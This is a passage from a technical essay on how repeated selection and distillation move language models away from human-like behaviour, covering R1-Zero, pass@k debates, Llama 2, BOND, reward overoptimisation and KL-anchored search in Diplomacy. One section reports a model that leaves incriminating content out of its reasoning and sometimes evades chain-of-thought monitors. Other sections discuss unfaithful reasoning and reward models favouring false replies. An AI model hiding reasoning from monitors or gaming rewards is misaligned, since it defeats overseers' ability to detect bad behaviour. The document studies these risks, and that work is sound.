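| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

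Dev1 did much worse than R1-Zero at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of readable examples, but Dev1 also lacked everything R1-Zero had learned over 10,400 updates, except what it learned from those examples. The drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much readable reasoning reduces performance. The final R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but still nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad and four points lower on graduate-level science. Other changes, such as the training on general tasks, could also explain those gaps.

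The test on the 7-billion-parameter model isolates the effect of the language reward better. With the reward, the model kept to one language throughout training. Its mathematics scores were comparable to those without the reward and its coding scores were slightly lower, so the reward fixed this part of the problem with little loss in performance. The small loss in coding might mean that mixing languages helps a little, but adding any second objective could lower scores by a similar amount.

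The repairs mostly changed the wording of reasoning that the loop had already selected. R1's starting examples were R1-Zero's own successful solutions, which people edited into a more human style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues say they chose this style because users find it more engaging, but they warn that it may lead people to trust the model more than they should. They also suspect that R1-Zero's raw reasoning had potential beyond "current human priors", which rewriting may lose.

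The language reward is also a narrow measure of readability. Text in perfect English can be impossible to follow and still get the full reward.

### Did training go beyond the base model?

R1-Zero solved far more problems than its base model on the first attempt. It is less clear whether such training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes rare solutions common. Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the expected pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1−p)^k.

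Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its tries, and training then makes it very reliable on one and much worse on the other.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

The trained model does far better with a single try. But with 256 tries, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model usually solves only one.

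Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Adding a KL penalty with R1-Zero's weight of 0.001 hardly changed pass@1 and made pass@128 much lower, so a penalty this weak didn't preserve the lost solutions.

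Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25.

They conclude that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model's distribution, partly because the trained model's responses have low perplexity under the base model. But that comparison used only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model. Perplexity is also an average per token, so it can hide a large difference over a whole response. Over 5,000 tokens, a 1% higher perplexity makes a response about e^50 times less likely.

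A finite number of samples also can't prove that a solution was outside the base model's support, though it can show roughly how rare the solution was. If a model fails all 1,024 tries, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.29% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If it finds the solution once in a million tries on average, 1,024 tries have only a 0.1% chance of including it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. Their sampling method also discarded the least likely tokens at each step, those outside the top 95% of probability, so it couldn't produce some outputs that were within the model's support.

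Liu and colleagues argued the opposite in their 2025 work on ProRL, or prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argue that longer training expands the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or training on answers that a program can check.) Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training might do this. Yue and colleagues' main experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so they don't settle what happened in R1-Zero's much larger run.

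Evidence from 2026 suggests that both sides are partly right. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 tries. A noticeable share of these became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems fell, which shows that pass@256 can drop even when a model learns to solve new problems.

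Some of the gains may be luck. A problem with a success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of going unsolved in one set of 256 tries and a 40% chance of being solved in the next, even without any training in between.

Chen and colleagues also explain the losses. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries is almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it still shifts probability towards the solutions the model already produces most often. They overstate this slightly, because a model with a true success rate of only 0.5% could get one success in eight by luck, and its pass@256 would be 72%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

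Training only on problems where all eight tries had failed raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's. This is stronger evidence of new ability than the tracked problems provide, because there were no correct outputs to reinforce. Training could only make the observed mistakes less likely and move probability to outputs the model had not tried. GRPO, as R1-Zero used it, gets no signal from a group of tries that all fail, because they all receive the same reward.

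*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points to the same gap in standard training, which gets no successful examples from problems that require new reasoning. The paper tests for new ability by checking whether previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of samples, so it makes no claim about what was possible in principle.

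*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) is more sceptical. Its method protects rare solutions that the base model already has, but the paper argues that adding new ones still requires something else, such as distillation from another model, search or tools. Yue and colleagues did find that a model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every k they tested.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that training can get stuck if the base model rarely chooses the right steps. Training may instead reinforce flawed steps that sometimes lead to the right answer, because those also earn rewards. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the current consensus that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model can already do but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of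 its ability.

This dispute matters much less for safety than it might seem. Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, a trained model can behave in ways that were extremely rare before training. In the exact calculation, reweighting alone made a one-in-a-million reply the usual one. An overseer who had watched the base model for months would probably never have seen that reply.

### Unlike human text, unreadable or unfaithful

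A model's written reasoning can be unlike human text, unreadable to humans, or unfaithful to the computation that produced the answer. R1-Zero is often used as an example in discussions of all three, but none of these properties implies the others.

KL divergence from the human distribution measures how unlike human text the reasoning is, not how hard it is to read. A solution that checks the same sum twelve times is unlike anything a person would write, but anyone can follow it. Reasoning that switches between English and Chinese is also unusual, but a bilingual reader may have no trouble with it. A mathematician's private notes, by contrast, are human text that almost nobody else can read.

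Readability depends on the reader, so the natural way to test it is to ask people to follow the reasoning and find its mistakes. R1's language reward and filtered examples address some of the obvious obstacles to reading, but they don't test whether anyone understands the reasoning.

Reasoning is faithful if it helps determine the answer, which a tester can check by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. In STaR's train-station example, every sentence was readable and human-like, but the reasoning hadn't determined the answer. R1's fluent first-person style is therefore weak evidence about how it reaches its answers, particularly since Guo and colleagues trained it to write that way. A peer reviewer of their paper told Science News, for *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, that it was premature to draw conclusions about what happens inside any DeepSeek model.

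OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports lower monitorability than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning is less able to detect bad behaviour. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

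This problem differs from R1-Zero's because reasoning can be in clear English and still leave out information that a monitor needs. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It also says that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. Even so, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model without relying on its written reasoning.

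Some of the reasoning may also move out of the text. Astra uses a looped architecture, which can pass information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps, though they were not necessarily worried that it made Astra itself harder to monitor. If that happened, a developer could keep the written text very close to human writing and still learn little about how the model reached its decisions.

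## Selection by learned preferences: Llama 2 and BOND

A checker like R1-Zero's needs an answer key, and nobody can write one for a reply to an annoyed customer. Developers of chat assistants instead ask people to compare pairs of replies, train a reward model to predict their choices, and use that model to select replies. The reward model is the closest real counterpart to the shop's overseer. It also adds a second kind of drift, because it learned from an earlier generator's replies and becomes less reliable as the generator moves away from them.

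### Llama 2's rounds

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta built its chat model this way. Meta first fine-tuned a pretrained language model on 27,540 examples of good answers from its annotators, so the starting point was roughly an imitator of people. The annotators then made over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose the better of two replies from different versions of the model. Meta trained two reward models on these choices, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

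In each round, the latest 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote several replies to every prompt, and the best reward model available at the time picked one. Meta then fine-tuned the base model on the chosen replies to make the next version. Meta calls this rejection sampling, and it is best-of-n followed by distillation. As with STaR, restarting from the base model gave limited protection against drift because the previous version had written the training data.

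Up to the third version, each version's training data came only from the version before it. The third version was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta noticed this by reading outputs and left the cause to future research. Either repeated selection or finite sampling could explain it, since both can make good replies disappear.

For later versions, Meta added the best outputs of all earlier rounds to the training data. Meta says this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures. Mixing in old data protects old skills much better than it limits new behaviour. Suppose half the training data comes from the first round's selected replies and half from the latest round's, and the model copies the mixture exactly. Every reply then keeps at least half of its first-round probability. But a reply that the latest round's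 data alone would make 1,000 times as likely as under the base model is still at least 500 times as likely.

The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63% of held-out helpfulness comparisons. Agreement was 81% when the annotator had called one reply significantly better, but only 55% when the difference was negligible. Repeated best-of-n keeps drifting by selecting on such fine distinctions. Random errors would mostly slow the loop, but a network tends to make the same error each time, so replies with a quirk it overrates can be selected in round after round.

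Meta didn't report the KL divergence from the starting model after each round. It did check its reward models against one trained on public comparisons, and saw no sign that they were diverging from human preferences. Meta suggests that updating the reward models between rounds may have helped. GPT-4 preferred the latest version to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators preferred it in 36% of comparisons and called another 31.5% ties. GPT-4 and the human evaluators judged different prompts, so the gap is only rough evidence that automatic judges rated the model too highly.

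Meta kept the method for Llama 3. The latest model typically writes 10 to 30 replies per prompt, and a reward model picks the best (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). If distillation were perfect, three rounds at 20 replies each would be equivalent to picking the best of 8,000 replies.

### Matching the whole best-of-n distribution

Llama 2 learned from selected replies as if they were ordinary training examples. BOND, which Sessa and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, trains the generator to match the distribution those replies come from. For a reply y, let P_<(y) be the probability that a draft from p_0 scores lower, and P_≤(y) the probability that it scores no higher. The probability that best-of-n returns y is

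$$p_{\text{best}}(y) = p_0(y)\;P_{\le}(y)^{\,n-1}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{P_{<}(y)}{P_{\le}(y)}\right)^{i-1}.$$

The power of P_≤ makes low-ranked replies rarer, and the sum corrects for identical drafts. If the model drafts y 10% of the time and a lower-scoring reply 60% of the time, best-of-two returns y with probability 0.1 × 0.7 × (1 + 0.6/0.7), or 13%.

A network can only approximate this target, and as with the filtered model, its errors depend on the direction of the KL divergence used in training. For example, the target might give 49.5% to each of two good replies and 1% to a poor one.

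| | Target | Narrow generator | Spread-out generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First good reply | 49.5% | 98% | 33.3% |
| Second good reply | 49.5% | 1% | 33.3% |
| Poor reply | 1% | 1% | 33.3% |
| KL(generator \|\| target) | | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| KL(target \|\| generator) | | 1.59 | 0.36 |

The first divergence is lower for the generator that has nearly lost a good reply, and the second is lower for the one that writes the poor reply a third of the time. BOND minimises a weighted sum of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence. In a news summarisation test, equal weights brought the generator close to the target in both directions. They also raised the percentile of its outputs about as much as KL(generator || target) alone did, while KL(target || generator) alone raised it less.

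Estimating the target for a large n takes many drafts, so BOND reaches it in small steps. An anchor model starts as a copy of p_0, and the generator learns to match the best of two drafts from the anchor. The anchor then moves towards the generator, and the next step selects from the anchor's improved drafts. With exact distillation, ten steps correspond to best-of-1,024.

The practical version, J-BOND, draws one reply from the generator and two from the anchor for each prompt. Part of the training teaches the generator to copy the better anchor reply. The rest penalises the generator's reply by ln 16, but only if it scores below both anchor replies. A median reply scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(ln 16)/4, or −ln 2. This equals ln 0.5, the logarithm of its percentile, which is the reward that best-of-n implicitly maximises.

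J-BOND's anchor moves a little after every training step:

$$\theta_{\text{anchor}} \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{anchor}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{generator}}.$$

Here θ denotes a model's weights. With η = 0.02, the anchor trails the generator by about 50 steps. On Google's Gemma 7B, this raised reward as much as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, with a much lower KL divergence from the starting model. So some of the movement away from the starting model under abrupt replacement did not increase reward, and averaging the weights probably cancels part of that movement.

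Sessa and colleagues also compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, using fixed penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for diverging from the starting model. At a given KL divergence, J-BOND reached a higher reward than REINFORCE did with any of these penalties. The fixed reward model used for selection also produced these scores, so they can't show on their own that people would prefer J-BOND's outputs. J-BOND also did better in side-by-side comparisons and on standard benchmarks, which are better evidence. Google used the method for several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

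### A moving anchor limits speed

J-BOND's KL divergence from the starting model rose linearly. This matches the exact calculation, in which each round of best-of-n after the first few adds about ln n. An optional extra penalty for leaving the anchor slowed the rise and improved the trade-off between reward and divergence, but the anchor kept moving toward the generator.

A short derivation shows why such a penalty can't limit the total distance. Suppose each round maximises a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the previous generator. The best solution multiplies the probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescales. Doing this k times gives

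$$p_k(x)\;\propto\;p_0(x)\,e^{\,k\,r(x)/\beta},$$

which, as for R1-Zero, is also the solution for a fixed anchor at p_0 with a penalty k times weaker. If the rewards of p_0's outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the divergences are

$$KL(p_k\,||\,p_{k-1}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad KL(p_k\,||\,p_0) = k^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

If the penalty limits each round's divergence to 0.1 nats, the generator can be 10 nats from its starting point after ten rounds and 90 after thirty. Doubling β cuts each round's divergence to 0.025 nats, but the generator still reaches 10 nats after twenty rounds. With a fixed anchor and the original β, it would stay at 0.1 nats however many rounds the developer ran.

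J-BOND has no natural stopping point either, except where the anchor's drafts all score the same. Sessa and colleagues consider it an advantage that developers don't have to choose n or a penalty weight in advance. They also warn that too large an n eventually exploits flaws in the reward model, and without a preset n, the developer has to notice when that begins.

Meta used a different penalty when it added reinforcement learning after the fourth version of Llama 2. The penalty pulled the model towards "the original policy", with a weight of 0.005 for the largest model. That policy stayed fixed during this stage of training. If it was the checkpoint that rejection sampling had produced, the penalty did not count any drift from earlier rounds.

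### When the reward stops tracking human preferences

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a generator can move before a reward model's scores become misleading. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of outputs ranked by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

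The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods, and β is not a penalty weight here. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell later. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at the peak.

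Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The effective n is close to 1,000 after five exact rounds of best-of-four and close to 60,000 after eight, so the curve should also describe repeated selection with a fixed reward model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would be 0.67 after one round and 1.25 after five, then fall to 1.01 after ten, while the proxy score would keep rising.

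In these experiments, penalising KL divergence from the starting model worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. PPO, the training method they used, also discourages the model from moving away from a recent version of itself. This slowed the growth in KL divergence and seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, for reasons they couldn't explain.

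Methods that train the generator directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve used for reinforcement learning to these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

The gold model is more reliable than the people it stands in for, because its scores count as correct by definition in the experiment. Real annotators can prefer a reply that only looks right, such as the false claim about the van.

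### Does retraining the reward model restore it?

Gao and colleagues also worked out what retraining might achieve. Split a distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each. If every stage follows the original curve from its own beginning, it earns (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k).$$

Retraining adds βd ln k to the gold score and moves the peak k times further away, so four stages would allow sixteen times the KL divergence before the score began to fall. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same and that the square roots of KL divergence add up across stages. The second assumption holds exactly in the normal-distribution example above. But Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of stages.

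In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining over four rounds. They used a 410-million-parameter generator, mostly with a 70-million-parameter reward model. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest generator's replies to 1,000 instructions.

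After one round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats. When later rounds restarted the generator from its original fine-tuned version, the gold score stayed positive past that point. This was true even when each reward model learned only from the newest comparisons, so the improvement didn't come just from having more data. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed but never closed, and gains shrank after the third round. In every round, the two scores diverged again once the generator had moved far enough.

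The choice of starting point mattered a great deal. When each round continued from the previous generator, the KL divergence accumulated, and a generator that had already exploited its reward model didn't recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while restarted generators that sampled comparisons the same way kept improving. This doesn't refute the hopeful formula, because each round ran for a set 6,000 steps and the first had already optimized too far. Shorter rounds might have avoided the damage.

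Restarting protects against divergence more here than it does in STaR or Llama 2, because Wolf and colleagues carried over only comparisons, not outputs for the new generator to copy. The comparisons can train the new reward model to give the last generator's habits lower scores. The restarted generator begins with no divergence, and training moves it away again only where the improved reward model favors the change.

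The number of comparisons sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true reward of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the generator moves K nats from its starting point, the average gain in true reward is at most

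$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to any one prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, curves of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

The distance the formula allows grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Each later round of exact best-of-four adds about ln 4 nats, so the total number of comparisons would have to quadruple every round to keep up. Weekly batches of constant size would soon fall behind. But the theorem assumes that someone fixes the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about their rewards. Llama 2's annotators compared replies from generators that earlier rounds had already improved, so fresh comparisons may support more movement than the formula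 allows, though Aouad and colleagues don't settle how much more.

Fresh comparisons therefore restore much of the reward model's accuracy, at least in simulation, but they don't bring the generator closer to the human distribution. An accurate reward model can still give high scores to replies that people like but would almost never write. The comparisons are also only as reliable as the annotators' judgement of unfamiliar replies.

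### Distillation that reduces the distance

Distillation usually carries drift from one round to the next, but it can also discard some of it. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) first train a "teacher" aggressively on a fixed batch of solutions, letting it move far from where it started. They then train the model that wrote the batch as a "student", raising the probability of words that the teacher made more likely and lowering the probability of the others. A clip like PPO's keeps each change small.

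The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a language model already trained to reason at length, on competition mathematics with checked answers. Each batch had 1,000 problems and 16 solutions per problem. The scores are averages over three competitions, and the KL divergence is per token.

| Model | Average score | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 67.9 | 0 |
| Teacher, first batch | 73.8 | 0.041 |
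| Student, first batch | 71.1 | 0.010 |
| Teacher checkpoint with less divergence | 70.6 | 0.022 |
| Student, third batch | 76.4 | 0.037 |
| Student, sixth batch | 80.6 | 0.073 |

The first student kept a little over half of the teacher's gain with a quarter of its divergence. Stopping early, after only ten training steps, probably doesn't explain this alone, because the other teacher checkpoint had diverged twice as far as the student and still scored slightly lower. Much of the teacher's divergence apparently did not improve its accuracy.

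The advantage persisted as the loop continued. The third student scored higher than the first teacher at a slightly smaller distance from the base model. Without distillation, a second batch raised the teacher's score only from 73.8 to 74.0, while its divergence grew to 0.054. A second batch starting from the checkpoint with less divergence lowered the score to 68.4.

But distillation didn't stop the drift. The student's divergence rose with every batch and was seven times as large after the sixth as after the first. In the fourth batch, the method rewarded differences from an earlier student, and the new student ended up further from the base model than its teacher was. Each student starts from the previous one, so the clip limits how fast the student moves, much as a moving anchor does.

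These figures may not generalise. The selector checked answers instead of predicting preferences, and the base model was already some way from imitating people. One of the three competitions was also used to choose the training settings, and the first teacher gained most on that one. Even 0.010 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a 10,000-token solution, compared with about 13 for a whole reply after ten exact rounds of best-of-four.

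## Diplomacy: search tied to a fixed model of human play

Penalising a system for departing from a fixed model of human behaviour should limit its drift, however many rounds of selection and distillation it goes through. The clearest test comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which an agent that stops playing like a human also loses the cooperation of human players.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. Each starts with three or four units, and anyone who controls 18 of the 34 supply centres wins outright. On every turn, the players write orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including a rival's. Support counts only if it matches the other unit's order exactly. If Germany supports a French move into Belgium but the French army goes to Burgundy, the support has no effect. In the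 no-press version, players can't send messages, so they have to use shared habits and earlier orders to guess what the others will do.

A Go program does not need to do this. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that at least breaks even on average against an opponent with any habits. In Diplomacy, many sets of habits work well for players who share them and badly for anyone who doesn't, much as driving on the left is safe only where everyone else does it.

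### Self-play from scratch

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, without any human games. A player can have more than 10^20 possible sets of orders in a turn, so a proposal network first generates a short list for each player. A search then looks for an equilibrium among the listed moves, which is a mix of moves where no player could do better by changing only their own. A second network estimates the value of the resulting positions. The proposal network is then trained to produce the search's choices directly, so it acts as the generator and the equilibrium search acts as the selector. To find moves that the proposal network would never generate, DORA also alters the orders of units around a random spot on the map and keeps the changes that help.

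In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. For the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent among six copies of another. An agent as good as its six opponents would average one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot, an older agent, runs a similar search on networks trained to imitate people. The last four rows involve a version of the new method that started from human-imitating networks instead of random ones.

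| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-initialised agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-initialised agent | 0.5% |
| Human-initialised agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-initialised agent | 2.2% |

SearchBot does badly among six DORAs, which would not happen if DORA were simply a weak player. The two DORA runs differ only in their random seed, yet each does poorly among copies of the other. Each run seems to have developed its own conventions, and nothing in the training favoured human ones.

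### Starting from a human model is not enough

The human-initialised agent, which reached 36.3%, worked best when its training was restricted in two ways. Its search drew proposals from the original human-trained network, never from the updated one, and the researchers stopped training early. The result therefore doesn't show that it is enough to start from an imitator of people and let self-play improve it.

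Even with these restrictions, it had moved far from human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that it predicted only 37.8% of people's orders, compared with 29.1% for DORA, which was trained without human games.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then tracked several agents throughout training. They measured each agent's score against six human-like opponents, and how often its network's most probable order matched the human one in about 630 games held out from training. DNVI started from a human imitator and then trained by ordinary self-play, with its proposals free to change. Both DNVI and DORA moved away from human play during training and ended up far behind on both measures. Diplodocus-High also started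 from a human imitator, but its search included a penalty for departing from that imitator. Its score rose substantially while its predictions of human orders stayed accurate.

This comparison has unusually few confounds, because DNVI and Diplodocus-High had the same network design, both started from human play, and used the same search settings in the test. They differed mainly in the search that produced their training targets. Besides the penalty, the two searches differed in how they found equilibria, but the penalty is much more likely to be the reason for the gap. Starting from human play therefore influences how self-play develops but doesn't keep it close to human play.

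### The penalty, with two moves

Jacob and colleagues call their method piKL. Each player's search maximises

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\,KL(\pi\,||\,\tau),$$

where π is the player's policy in the current position, u(π) is its expected payoff given how the others play, and τ is the anchor, a fixed network trained to imitate people. The number λ sets the price of each nat of divergence.

The search runs many iterations. In each one, every player draws a move from their current policy, and the search updates Q(a), the average payoff that move a would have earned against the others' moves so far. The next policy is

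$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)+\lambda\ln\tau(a)}{\kappa+\lambda}\right).$$

The κ term adds randomness, which shrinks as the search proceeds. The formula gives the policy that maximises the average of Q, minus λ times the KL divergence, plus κ times the policy's entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability). When κ is zero, the formula reduces to τ(a)e^(Q(a)/λ), rescaled to sum to one. This is the same reweighting as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with λ in place of β.

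Suppose a player can either give a neighbour the conventional support or launch a surprise attack. The anchor assigns these moves probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the search estimates their values at 0.20 and 0.25 of a win. κ is zero in the table.

| λ | Support | Surprise attack | KL from the anchor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 5.7% | 94.3% | 1.96 |
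| 0.001 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | 2.30 |

The attack becomes the more likely move once its payoff advantage exceeds λ times the logarithm of the odds against it, which here is λ ln 9. This threshold is 0.22 at λ = 0.1 and 0.022 at λ = 0.01. The actual advantage is 0.05, so the attack is the more likely move at λ = 0.01 but not at λ = 0.1.

If people launched the attack only once in a million such turns, it would need an advantage of 1.38 at λ = 0.1, which is more than the value of winning the game. At λ = 0.001, it would need an advantage of only 0.014. The penalty can therefore rule out very rare moves or barely hinder them, depending on λ.

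### How far the penalty lets a policy go

The search could always copy the anchor, which would cost it nothing in penalties. The best policy must do at least as well as that, so

$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,KL(\pi\,||\,\tau)\;\ge\;u(\tau),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad KL(\pi\,||\,\tau)\;\le\;\frac{u(\pi)-u(\tau)}{\lambda}\;\le\;\frac{R}{\lambda},$$

where R is the gap between the best and worst payoffs available in that position. Jacob and colleagues prove a similar bound for the search's average policy, with any number of players and an extra error term that shrinks as the search runs longer. Diplomacy scores lie between 0 and 1, so the divergence in any position is at most 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001.

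Once κ is negligible, the reweighting also caps the density ratio at e^(R/λ). The quantilizer's guarantee then applies again, so expected harm is at most e^(R/λ) times the anchor's. At λ = 0.1, the cap is about 22,000 if a single move can decide the game, but only 1.65 in the example above, where the payoffs differ by 0.05.

Neither bound depends on the number of rounds. Even after a thousand rounds of training, the search's policy in each position will be within R/λ of τ, because τ remains the same network.

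Suppose the shop's selector scores the short apology 0.5, the honest delivery date 0.7 and the false claim about the van 0.9, and each round maximises this score minus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the anchor. With the staff's own distribution as a fixed anchor, the model makes the false claim in 24% of replies after the first round, twelve times the staff's rate, and stays at 24% in every later round. With a moving anchor, the rate rises from 24% after one round to 73% after two and 95% after three.

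The bound applies to each decision separately, so in a game with 20 decisions, the divergence between whole courses of play can reach 20 times R/λ. The bound also limits only divergence from the anchor, so it does not include any error in how the anchor models human play.

### Search can predict people better than imitation does

Jacob and colleagues first added piKL to networks trained only to imitate people. They didn't retrain the networks on the results, so this was one round of selection without distillation.

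With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitator did, and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of it. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.001, the agent was both stronger and more human-like than searches with no penalty, scoring about 5% higher and predicting human orders about 6% better. The gain in strength was smaller in a mixed pool of eight agents, where the penalised search averaged 32.9% and an unpenalised one 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points.

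For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used the same kind of tree search as AlphaGo Zero. That search already behaves roughly as if it penalised divergence from the network that proposes the moves, and the constant c in its formula sets the strength of the penalty. In AlphaGo Zero, this network was the program's own latest version, so it changed every time the program improved. Jacob and colleagues instead used a fixed network that imitated human players.

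| Human moves predicted | Imitator alone | With search, c = 2 | With search, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess players rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Moderate search predicted strong players' moves better than pure imitation did. For the weakest chess players, only a heavier penalty improved predictions, and by just 0.2 points. Some search settings predicted moves better than the imitation model and beat it in more than 90% of games.

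Selection normally moves a model away from people, but a little search can bring an imitator closer to them by supplying some of the calculation it lacks. Imitators play worse than the strong players they learn from. The chess network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 falls hundreds of Elo points short of them, probably because those players think ahead and the network doesn't. Because the base model p_0 differs from the human distribution h, moving away from p_0 can at first mean moving towards h. Beyond some point, further search moves the model away from both, as the column for c = 0.5 shows.

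Jacob and colleagues also measured how much probability the search assigned to the moves people actually made. This measure also improved in both games after they adjusted how they derived probabilities from the search.

### Putting the anchor inside the loop

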